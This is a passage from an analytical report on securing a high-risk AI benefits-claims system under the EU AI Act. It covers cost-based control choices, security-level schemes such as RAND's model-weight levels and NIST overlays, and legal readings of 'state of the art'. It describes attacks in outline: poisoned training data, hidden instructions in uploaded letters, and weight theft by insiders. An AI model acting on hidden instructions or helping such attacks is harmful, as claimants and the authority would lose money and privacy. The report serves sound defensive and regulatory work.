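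| Annual probability of success | Average yearly loss prevented | Spending limit at k = 1 | Spending limit at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% without the control, 1% with it | €80,000 | €80,000, so the company may refuse | €240,000, so the company must adopt it |
| 0.5% without the control, 0.1% with it | €8,000 | €8,000, so the company may refuse | €24,000, so the company may refuse |

In the first case, the answer changes when k reaches 1.875, the cost divided by the average loss prevented; in the second, it changes when k reaches 18.75. A tenfold error in the probabilities therefore matters more here than the choice between k = 1 and k = 3.

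At k = 1, the company could refuse even a perfect control at this price, because removing the whole 5% risk would save only €100,000 a year on average, less than the control costs. Anyone who thinks a benefits system should have some protection against a €2 million fraud at this price needs a k above 1.

The period also matters. If the €150,000 were a one-off cost for a control that lasted five years, C would be €30,000 a year, and the company would have to adopt the control even at k = 1.

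Controls also affect each other's value. Once the first control has cut the risk to 1%, a second one can prevent an average loss of at most €20,000 a year. The company should therefore work out what each control adds to those already in place. Otherwise it could bundle a cheap, useful control with an expensive, useless one and reject both because the bundle costs too much.

### When nobody knows the probability

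The company has no reliable way to measure the 5% in the example. Attacks on claims models are too new for good statistics, and attackers change their methods when a defence appears. AISI's cyber tests also suggest that such a figure can go out of date within months.

The company can reduce the problem by using the formula to calculate how much a control must lower the probability of a loss to be worth adopting. At k = 3, a control costing €150,000 a year must lower the annual probability of a €2 million loss by at least 2.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one such loss every forty years on average. Fraud investigators can discuss whether this is plausible without agreeing on an exact probability.

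Sometimes the plausible range of starting risk is too wide for the formula to settle whether to adopt the control. At k = 3, this happens if the risk could be anywhere between 0.5% and 5%. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would resolve such uncertainty in favour of precaution, which here means adopting the control. The company still needs some evidence for the upper end of the range, such as past frauds or its own test results, because otherwise precaution would justify spending money to defend against any imaginable attack.

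The estimate also has to account for the attacker's alternatives. If the ring can switch from poisoning to doctored bank statements and steal the same money, a control against poisoning may hardly change the probability of the loss. Δp should measure how much the control reduces the probability of losing the money by any route.

### When other people bear the loss

The company pays for the control, but the authority and the claimants suffer most of the harm from an attack. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company only €200,000 in lost business. If it used that figure for L, the average yearly loss prevented would fall to €8,000, and it could refuse the control even at k = 3.

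The remedy is to count everyone's losses in L. The AI Act supports this, because Article 9 concerns harm to people, not the provider's profits. Article 9(9) also requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. These groups could well include people living on a disability benefit.

Even a correct total doesn't show who bears the loss. A €2 million loss might fall on the public budget, or it might mean that 400 disabled people each go without €5,000. The formula gives the same result in both cases, although the second is worse. The company could use a higher k when the loss falls on people who can't absorb it and had no say in the decision. That would be a moral judgement, and the company should record it as one.

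Providers are also likely to pass the cost of safety on to the public, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out. If the system became too expensive, the authority might go back to checking every claim by hand, and honest claimants might wait longer. That is a reason to count the costs carefully, though a provider that wants to save money can also use it to argue for less protection.

### When the harm has no price

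Money is a good measure of the harm from a fraudulent payment and a fairly good measure of the harm from a delayed benefit. It is much less suitable for measuring the harm from exposing someone's psychiatric history, or from an attacker training a model to treat letters from one clinic as unreliable. People disagree about what such harms are worth, and many would say that rights shouldn't be traded against a company's costs.

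One reply is that a company puts a price on the harm anyway when it refuses a control. Suppose a €150,000 control would prevent an average of fifty disclosures of health records a year. A company that refuses it at k = 1 is valuing the harm from each disclosure at less than €3,000. If the company writes that figure down, claimants and regulators can at least object to it.

This makes the decision more honest, but it doesn't show that €3,000 is the right price, or that a right price exists. A better approach is to keep the most serious harms out of the formula. The company would first set a limit that cost can't change, for example that no outsider can retrieve a claimant's medical records through the system in any of its tests. It would then use cost only to choose between sets of controls that meet the limit.

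This fits the two tests in Article 9(5) better than the formula alone, because a risk can be unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. prEN 18228 also separately covers acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but only in an informative annex. The company still has to decide which harms the limit should cover and how strict it should be. If the limit covers too few harms, the formula will still put a price on rights, and if it covers too many, the company may find that no affordable system can meet it.

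## Fixed security levels as an alternative to case-by-case judgement

The claims company has to list the threats, set limits and choose controls itself, then defend all of these decisions to a regulator. Other security schemes settle most of this in advance. They sort systems into levels and list the controls for each level, so an organisation mainly has to find its system's level and apply the listed controls.

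### One minimum for every AI system

The simplest scheme has only one level. In December 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as EN 304 223, a common minimum for AI security. The standard sets out 13 principles, from design to the disposal of old models. Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements or "should" for recommendations. The standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

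In ETSI's terms, the claims company is a *developer* and the authority is a *system operator*. The company must test the system before releasing it and keep an audit trail of its models, data sets and prompts. It must also publish a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, for each model component it passes on. The authority must run its own tests before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and have a recovery plan. The same requirements would apply to a system that recommends library books.

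An auditor can check most of these provisions quickly, for example by confirming that a hash exists. The requirement that developers and operators ensure AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to check, because it doesn't specify how strong the attacks are. Yet ETSI also accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. The fixed list therefore leaves the same difficulty as the first sentence of Article 15(5).

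The standard is useful where a defence is missing. If the company can't resolve a threat, such as instructions hidden in medical letters, it must tell the authority, which must tell the officials who use the system. The monitoring provision is weaker than its description in AI News suggests, because operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them for data drift or poisoning.

ETSI also leaves some room for judgement. Operators choose controls by weighing several considerations, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Developers must give confidential training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) "proportionate protections". Operators may use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if they justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls.

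Other provisions are too strict. One allows training data that isn't based on public sources to be present only in training and development environments. For the claims system, that data consists of the authority's past cases, which officials need every day for appeals and renewals. Read literally, the rule would forbid the authority to keep its own case archive in its ordinary records system. The rule presumably covers only the copies prepared for training, but the text doesn't limit it to them.

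ETSI is also drafting standards for specific product types under the Cyber Resilience Act, such as browsers, password managers and smart door locks. These standards tie requirements to a product's intended purpose and foreseeable use. A concrete list of requirements is easier to write for a narrow category, because two door locks have more in common than two AI systems. But software for checking benefit claims is not among the product types the Act singles out, so the claims company can't rely on such a list.

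### Levels based on consequences

US federal agencies sort their systems by how much harm a security failure could do. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, an agency separately rates the possible harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system.

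SP 800-53B sets a *baseline*, or starting list of controls, for each level. The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

If an American agency ran the claims system, it might rate availability as low, because officials could check claims by hand for a few days. Confidentiality and integrity would be at least moderate, since a leak would expose health records and a poisoned model could leave disabled people without money for weeks. The system as a whole would then be rated moderate.

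The agency could also argue for the high level. FIPS 199 gives loss of life and life-threatening injury as examples of severe harm to individuals, and some claimants may depend on the benefit to pay for medical care. The high baseline adds penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and a separate environment for testing changes.

NIST is adapting these baselines to AI through *overlays*, which adjust a set of controls for a particular kind of system or use. In an annotated outline for the first overlay, NIST (2026) assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it.

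The outline gives eleven example controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and NIST mainly explains how to apply them to AI. For example, *least privilege*, the rule that everyone gets only the access they need, also covers training pipelines and AI agents. The other six go beyond the baseline and include threat modelling by developers, safeguards against copying data out of the system, and detection of unauthorised commands.

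NIST lists 48 further controls and enhancements that it may include, among them penetration testing. A moderate-level system could therefore receive a control that normally applies only at the high level, just because it uses AI.

One of the outline's two use cases, a model that scans job applicants' CVs, resembles the claims system. The model predicts who will succeed and screens out some applicants, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires. In both systems, strangers supply the documents and past decisions shape the next version. One proposed control would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The authority could limit the formats, but it has to accept letters from anyone who claims a benefit.

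The overlay covers *predictive AI*, which fits the part of the claims system that compares new claims with old ones. It is a poorer fit for the language model that reads the letters. NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands much as security software checks for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a form. Database commands have a fixed grammar, but an instruction to a language model can be any ordinary sentence. NIST plans a separate overlay for generative AI and says organisations can use several overlays together.

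That second overlay is not available yet. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the third quarter of the US fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. In October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. (The new name follows an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

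### Levels based on the attacker

Some schemes base their security levels on the likely attacker, because systems that could cause similar harm may attract different attackers. A hospital's heating controls and a bank's payment system might both be high-impact, but far more criminals would try to break into the payment system.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, has four main security levels:

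- **Level 1** protects against casual or accidental violations.
- **Level 2** protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- **Level 3** protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems.
- **Level 4** protects against similarly skilled attackers with extended resources and high motivation.

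The operator of a water plant can divide the plant into zones, set a target level for each, and compare that target with the level the zone achieves. The claims company could likewise set a higher target for the retraining process than for the page that shows officials their queue. The lists of controls would be harder to borrow because they are for industrial equipment.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act has three *assurance levels* for certificates. "Basic" aims to minimise known basic risks, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The level should still match the risk of the product's intended use.

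These levels differ most clearly in how the product is evaluated. At "basic", an evaluator at least reviews the technical documentation, and a certification scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products. "Substantial" adds a check for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests of the security functions. At "high", testers also try to break in as a skilled attacker would. Under the Act's definition, the assurance level does not measure how secure the product is, so two claims systems with identical safeguards could hold certificates at different levels because one was evaluated more thoroughly.

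### RAND's five levels for model weights

The best-known attacker-based levels for AI come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how to stop people stealing the weights of the most capable models. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It defined five categories of attacker by their resources and skills, each with a corresponding security level. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). As a rule, a defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. For example, eight methods score above 1 only for one or both of the two strongest categories, so the specific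 defences against them appear only at the top two levels. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of defences after further discussion with the experts.

The levels are cumulative. The table gives some of the controls that each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, software updates |
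| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, query limits for each login, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
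| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, no connection to outside networks |

The SL5 entry comes from a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. One control physically limits the connection out of the area that holds the weights, so that a thief couldn't extract them even if other defences failed.

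Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, so an organisation that already uses the American catalogue can see what SL5 adds. Even at this level the list isn't completely fixed, because the choice of US government rules for secure buildings depends on whether the company fears only theft or also sabotage. The draft also requires companies to screen all outside data for poisoning and other hostile content. It acknowledges that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a company could follow the whole list and still lack a reliable defence against poisoned data.

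### The claims system at SL3

RAND's SL2 is not enough for the claims company if it worries about a dishonest official copying the model, because that level does not cover insiders. At SL3, the company would limit how many queries each login can make, which would directly hinder the official. It would also require several people to approve sensitive access to the weights, run a programme against insider threats, and routinely sweep its premises for unauthorised devices.

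These measures would do little to protect claimants, who are more at risk from poisoning and leaked health records than from a stolen model. RAND deliberately excludes training data poisoning, and it covers prompt injection only when it leads to code execution. The fraud ring's letterhead attack could therefore still work at SL3.

RAND's first scale addresses the theft of frontier models' weights, so a level on it can't describe the security of a whole system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing the know-how behind AI systems and proposes a second scale for protecting it, also with five cumulative levels. A provider that said only that it had reached "level 3" would have to specify which scale it meant and what it was protecting.

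### Letting the company choose the attacker

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a compromise between fixed levels and individual judgement. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must set a *Security Goal* specifying which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and any other expected attackers, and it must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities.

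An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists security objectives and a measure for each. For example, a company should prevent unauthorised copying of unreleased weights by controlling access to the devices that store them and raising an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the Commission's AI Office. It must also describe how far its safeguards align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance.

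The company doesn't have to meet a numbered security level. Two companies with equally capable models could both sign, and one could plan for attacks by foreign intelligence agencies while the other argued that it didn't expect any. The AI Office would see both goals and could question the weaker one, which is better than having each company record its choice only internally.

The code contains one fixed threshold. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because there is little point in guarding a model when thieves can get a better one for free. But the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a stronger open model, so a model that a company has to guard closely one month may be exempt the next. It is also hard to judge which of two models is less capable when one is better at biology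 and the other at writing code.

These commitments protect the general-purpose model but not the past cases that the claims company uses to train its own system, even if it builds that system on a signatory's model.

### What fixed levels do better

The main argument for fixed levels is that they give different organisations the same idea of what "secure" means. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from predefined levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. This makes the requirements easier to tailor, but organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND considers these differences reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, when an organisation mainly risks its own money, but sees a problem when the consequences fall on society.

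The claims system is closer to the second case, because claimants bear much of the harm and have no say in the controls. Fixed levels would also help the authority as a buyer. A procurement officer will struggle to compare two suppliers that each submit a hundred-page justification of their own measures, but can easily see when a supplier has missed an item on a common list.

A common list of controls makes systems comparable only if organisations apply all of it. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from its AI overlays as suit them. Two agencies could therefore both say they use the same overlay yet have few controls in common.

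Fixed levels also help organisations that don't know which controls they lack. A small company with no security specialist might never think of recording where its public training data came from, but ETSI requires it. Under prEN 18282, the provider has to identify the relevant threats before it can choose from the standard's safeguards, so a threat it misses may leave a gap in its controls.

### Where somebody still has to decide

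With fixed levels, the judgement happens earlier, when somebody sets the thresholds. If RAND had required a feasibility score above 2 instead of 1, some defences could have moved to a higher level, and companies at the level below would not have needed them. The experts also agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, so the thresholds are least certain for the most expensive controls.

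Someone has to assign each system to a level. An agency that rates its own impact level has the same reason to be lenient as a provider that sets its own risk criteria, but one doubtful rating usually has a bigger effect. Under the cost rule, a slightly higher risk justifies slightly more spending, whereas under fixed levels it adds a whole list of controls if it moves the system up a level.

Attackers can also become too capable for the level they were assigned. RAND based its scores on what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that this might change. Given AISI's December results, a lone claimant with a capable model might no longer belong in RAND's amateur category. RAND defines its categories by resources and skills and uses names such as "amateur" only as illustrations, so the company can move the claimant to a higher category without changing the scale, provided it notices that the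 claimant has become more capable.

A provider that works case by case can add a new threat to its own list within days, while a standards body may take years to revise a shared list. But once the standards body revises the list, the change also reaches providers who had never heard of the threat.

Fixed levels are harder to apply to unusual systems. ETSI's rule on training data, NIST's first overlay and RAND's SL3 each fit part of the claims system badly. Most of these schemes allow for such cases, for example through a written justification, a tailored overlay or an alternative measure, but each of these requires the case-by-case judgement that fixed levels were meant to replace.

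A list is still useful because the company has to justify leaving a control out, whereas without one a regulator may have to show that the company should have thought of it. The list is the better starting point for ordinary measures such as access control, logging and tested backups, because the claims system needs much the same protection as other software that holds sensitive records. For poisoning and hidden instructions, the company can't rely on any of these lists and has to work out its defences from how its own system reads and learns from documents.

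## What "state of the art" means

Article 8(1) of the AI Act requires providers to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account, but the Act doesn't define the phrase. In a dispute over the claims system's defences, a regulator and the company could both appeal to it. The regulator would argue that other providers already do more, and the company would reply that nobody knows how to do more.

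In everyday speech, "state of the art" means the most advanced technology available. Machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for the model with the best score on a benchmark, and a model can lose that status within a week. An engineer who read Article 8(1) this way would think the company had to change its defences every time researchers published a better one.

### The definition in the draft standards

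CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that rests on "relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The definition covers products, processes and services, and its wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 vocabulary for standards writers. According to a note, the term refers to what people "currently and generally" accept as good technical practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research if that is still experimental or technologically immature.

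In AI security standards, "state of the art" is much closer to "what competent people now do" than to "the best anyone has achieved". A single paper's result is not a consolidated finding, but it probably becomes one once several teams have reproduced it and engineers have used the technique for a while without serious unexpected problems.

The definition largely repeats the one in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which set out how the drafters should understand the term. The Commission made acceptance as good practice part of the definition, whereas CEN-CENELEC moved it to the note and added "currently and generally". A well-proven technique that few companies use might count as state of the art under the draft's main wording alone, but the note and the Commission's version both suggest that it doesn't count yet.

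CEN-CENELEC also treats "state of the art" and "generally acknowledged state of the art" as synonyms. A German lawyer would hesitate to equate them, because German law attaches different duties to generally acknowledged engineering practice and to the state of the art.

### The three German grades

DVGW, the German association for gas and water, reports that legal writers have counted about forty phrases that German laws use to refer to technical progress. Lawyers now sort the main ones into three grades, which they trace to a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

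The law at issue in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court compared this yardstick with two weaker ones:

- **Generally accepted rules of technology** are what most practitioners accept and have tried in practice. A court can establish them by asking practitioners, but the law then always lags behind technical progress.
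- **State of the art** (*Stand der Technik*) is closer to the front of technical development. General acceptance is no longer decisive, so a court may have to take sides when experts disagree.
- **State of science and technology** covers whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If engineers can't yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

For the claims system, the lowest grade would include regular backups. The middle grade might add a new commercial tool for spotting doctored bank statements, even if few authorities had bought it. Under the highest grade, the company couldn't sell the system if scientists thought a safe system had to ignore every hidden instruction and nobody could build one that did.

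The German version of Article 8(1) uses the phrase *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines the adjective from the lowest grade with the noun from the middle one. The German wording doesn't settle much, because terms in EU law have their own meaning, shared across all the official languages. But German companies may well read the phrase as the middle grade they already know, while the note in prEN 18228 puts it nearer the lowest.

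### Best available techniques

EU environmental law has a similar-sounding but more demanding standard. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive (2010/75/EU), permits for large factories and power plants are based on the *best available techniques*. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means that the techniques exist on a scale that lets the industry use them under economically and technically viable conditions, and that the operator can reasonably access them.

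A technique can therefore qualify even if only a few plants use it, perhaps in another country, and without proof that the industry generally accepts it. The directive expressly includes costs in the assessment, while Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act do not.

The directive also sets out a process for deciding which techniques are best. Officials, industry and environmental groups exchange data on what plants emit, and the Commission then adopts conclusions that include emission levels. Authorities have four years to bring existing permits into line with new conclusions for a plant's main activity. The AI Act has no equivalent process for security controls. Resistance to attack is also much harder to measure than emissions, because attackers change their methods to defeat the controls.

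### Scientific and technical knowledge in product liability

Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer could escape liability for a defect by proving that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover it.

The United Kingdom's version of this defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned a strict rule into a test of reasonable care. In Case C-300/95 (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But it held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible when the product went on sale, whatever the industry's safety practices.

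The accessibility condition addresses an example from Advocate General Tesauro, the Court's adviser. He imagined a researcher in Manchuria describing a defect in a local Chinese-language journal, and thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of that article, unlike one in an international journal in English.

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It keeps the defence but extends the relevant time to the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance by supplying updates. A claimant whose only loss from a bad claims system is late payment has no claim under the Directive, though one who suffers medically recognised psychological harm might.

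The table compares all these yardsticks.

| Yardstick | What counts | Must the field generally accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (Germany) | Practice that most practitioners accept and have tried | Yes |
| State of the art (draft AI standards) | Developed capability based on consolidated findings | Yes, according to the note |
| State of the art (Germany) | Advanced measures that are ready for use | No |
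| Best available techniques | The most effective techniques an industry can viably use | No |
| State of science and technology (Germany) | Precautions the latest science considers necessary, even if nobody can build them | No |
| Scientific and technical knowledge (product liability) | The most advanced accessible knowledge about defects | No |

The liability test concerns knowledge of a defect, while the others concern what to do about a risk. The claims company could therefore use every generally accepted safeguard and still be liable for a weakness that a published paper had described.

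### Rating a control by recognition and proof

A provider still needs a way to tell whether a particular control is state of the art. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, has written a guideline for this. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helped to publish it in English because, according to ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, laws demand the state of the art without explaining it in detail. The guideline isn't binding, but according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), it often comes up in audits, procurement and supervision.

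TeleTrusT (2023) starts from the Kalkar grades and defines the state of the art as "the best performance of an IT security measure available on the market" for achieving the law's security objective. It rates each technical measure using questions about how far experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, so that measures can be sorted into the three grades, and the rater must justify each answer. An average score then places the measure on a chart. Security experts rate each contribution anonymously, and a panel discusses the results and can reject the contribution.

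Measures move across the chart as they age. A new technique starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as use spreads and standards describe it. Experts can also lose confidence in a measure, for example because somebody has broken it or the manufacturer no longer supports it. TeleTrusT says nobody should use such a measure any more, even if it is still on sale.

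*TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a slide deck from the consultancy UNINET, gives multi-factor login as an example of the state of the art. It rates post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) as not yet state of the art, though UNINET marks that rating as a constructed example.

Suppose the claims company wants to rate a filter that checks uploaded letters for hidden instructions before the language model reads them. The questions and scores below are invented. One point stands for the research grade, two for the state of the art and three for generally accepted rules.

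| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do leading experts recommend it? | Many do, as one safeguard among several | 2 |
| Do standards or official guidance describe it? | Some do, in general terms | 2 |
| Can a provider buy it as a finished product? | Yes, from several suppliers | 3 |
| Does it stop attackers who know how it works? | Often not | 1 |

The filter's average score is 2, so it counts as state of the art even though it fails against a skilled attacker. That failure held it to one point, but it earned three for being easy to buy, which raised the average. Averaging works tolerably for disk encryption, where products that sell well usually also work, but it is a poor way to judge controls whose effectiveness is in doubt, as it is for many AI defences.

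The TeleTrusT guideline assumes that each measure suits its purpose and leaves the individual case to the user. Its definition of "state of the art" is also relative, so the best filter on the market can qualify even if it works poorly. A provider could add its own rule that high scores on other criteria can't make up for a low score on effectiveness.

The experts listed as raters in the 2023 edition include employees of CrowdStrike, Hornetsecurity and other companies that sell security products. They know the market well but have an interest in what counts as the best on it. Anonymous rating and public discussion reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

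### A floor and a ceiling

A regulator would mostly treat the state of the art as a minimum. If competing claims systems all strip invisible text from letters before a model reads them, the company needs a good reason not to. Once the Commission has cited prEN 18282, the standard will probably be the main evidence of that minimum, because harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art", according to the recital quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

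TeleTrusT distinguishes laws that require organisations to comply with the state of the art from laws that only require them to consider it. Article 8(1) is the second kind, because it requires providers to take the state of the art "into account". A provider can presumably depart from the state of the art for a good reason, such as a filter that keeps rejecting genuine letters in Arabic, but not because it never looked at what others were doing.

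The phrase also limits what the company must do. Nobody can blame the company for lacking a filter that catches every hidden instruction if no such filter exists. This is fair, because otherwise any successful attack would prove a breach of the law.

But the ceiling limits what a regulator can ask of a particular technique, and other measures may reduce the same risk. Even if all filters are weak, the company can still require a second official to approve large payments, which is an old and generally accepted control.

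The ceiling doesn't make a dangerous system lawful either, because Article 9(5) still requires the residual risk to be acceptable. So although the AI Act uses a fairly modest yardstick, it can keep a system off the market, just as the strictest German grade can.

### Whether the yardstick moves after the sale

CEN-CENELEC's definition refers to capability "at a given time" but doesn't specify which time. Suppose the company sells the claims system in January 2028, and by mid-2029 a much better way of separating documents from instructions is common. The company would like to be judged by the practice of January 2028.

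There is a reasonable argument for judging a system against the state of the art when it is placed on the market. EU product law generally tests a product against the requirements in force at that time, and CEN-CENELEC says in the introduction to prEN 18228 that providers take the state of the art into account to determine whether a system is suitable "to be placed on the market". A manufacturer could hardly plan if every unit sold had to match each later improvement.

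The AI Act makes that argument hard to defend for software the company still maintains, because Articles 9 and 15 both cover the system's whole lifecycle. Even keeping protection at the same level requires new controls if attackers improve. A filter that stopped nine in ten doctored letters in 2028 may, unchanged, stop only half of them a year later.

The most workable reading is probably that the original design is judged against the state of the art at the date of sale, and that the company then has to review the design as practice changes. It wouldn't have to adopt every improvement, but it would have to explain why the remaining risk was still acceptable without the ones it left out. Each yearly retraining would be a good time for this review, because the company is already changing the model.

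TeleTrusT takes much the same view of ordinary IT security. It holds that evaluating measures once and then installing patches isn't enough, and that organisations should regularly compare what they use with the alternatives on the market. The association aims to revise its guideline every two years, with smaller revisions in between. That schedule suits firewalls and disk encryption, but two years is a long time in AI. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that the guideline's latest edition is a complete revision.

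### A defence published last month

Suppose researchers publish a training method in November 2028 that, in their tests, makes a language model ignore nearly all hidden instructions. In December, somebody attacks the claims system with a doctored letter. The company probably didn't have to use the method, because it was a single recent result. Nobody had yet run it in a live system, and other teams hadn't had time to try to break it.

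The state of the art does "not necessarily" include experimental research, which leaves some room for exceptions. If the main model suppliers all built an experimental method into their products within weeks, it could become accepted practice much faster than a firewall technique would. The age of a defence therefore matters less than what people have done with it since.

A software patch that is also a month old is different. Installing security updates promptly is accepted practice, so the company can't call last month's fix for its database experimental research.

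A company also has to take account of new attacks sooner than new defences. If the November paper had instead described a trick that fools systems like this one, the company would have to add the trick to its threat list and test for it without waiting for wider acceptance in the field. Under the liability rule in Case C-300/95, an accessible paper may be enough to defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The company may therefore have to know about a weakness before any accepted control fixes it. Until then, it can still warn the authority, increase manual checks or switch off the affected function.

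### A weak practice that everyone follows

Suppose no supplier of claims software runs tests for hidden instructions. A supplier might then say that leaving out the test is what everybody does and therefore the state of the art.

An American court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), holding that two tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radio receivers. Without radios, their masters missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter, and the two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The owners argued that few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

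The case doesn't bind European courts, but the definition in prEN 18228 leads to a similar result. It requires practice to be accepted as *good*, not merely common, and to be based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. If those findings show that hidden instructions are a serious weakness, ignoring them isn't good practice, even if the entire industry does so. "Generally accepted" would then have to mean accepted by competent people in security, not just by companies that sell claims software.

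Hand faulted an industry for ignoring an available device, so the analogy covers only safeguards that suppliers can obtain. A tug owner could buy a good radio cheaply, and any supplier can test for hidden instructions at modest cost. But if nobody sells a filter that reliably stops those instructions, Hand's argument can't be used to fault suppliers for lacking one.

Some laws let an industry write down its own practice, subject to outside approval. Operators of German critical infrastructure can propose a security standard for their sector, but it needs approval from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The water sector's standard was the first to be approved, in August 2017. TeleTrusT complained that it was unclear which criteria the sector had used to choose its measures and which the BSI had used to approve them.

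### AI-assisted vulnerability search

It is harder to decide whether a practice is state of the art when officials recommend it but many organisations haven't adopted it. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) said organisations should "start using already available AI capabilities", including open-source models, to find vulnerabilities. As a policy document, the plan creates no duty for the claims company, but it could still be evidence of what a careful company does.

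The same plan also gives good evidence that the practice wasn't generally accepted at the time. The Commission describes AI-powered security tools as fragmented, "insufficiently tested in operational environments" and far from large-scale use. It also says that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than it helps to fix them. A company that ran such a search and received four hundred reports would still have to fix the weaknesses to make its product safer.

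Another difficulty is that some developers give their strongest cyber models only to selected organisations, and the European Commission objects that the selection criteria are often unclear. A small claims company can't reasonably be required to use a model it isn't allowed to buy. The Commission planned a blueprint for access to these models and a secure testing platform, both by the end of 2026. Open models are easier to get, though they may find fewer vulnerabilities.

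Each yardstick gives a slightly different answer. Under the definition in prEN 18228, AI-assisted search was probably not yet state of the art in July 2026, because people still had to be told to start using it. TeleTrusT's definition would favour it sooner, because the tools are on the market and the definition is based on which one performs best. An argument from *The T.J. Hooper* would depend on cost and availability, and has grown stronger since the summer. AISI's December tests showed how cheaply a model can now break into a hardened network. The company can't assume that an ordinary subscription would give it the same capability, but a search of its own software no longer looks like an unnecessary expense.

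By the time the company has to meet Article 15, in December 2027 at the earliest, a regulator could well expect such a search of the ordinary software around the model. The company would be wise to record which tools it tried, what flaws they found and how quickly it fixed them. The search would not show that the model resists poisoned claims or hidden instructions, because these are not mistakes in the code.

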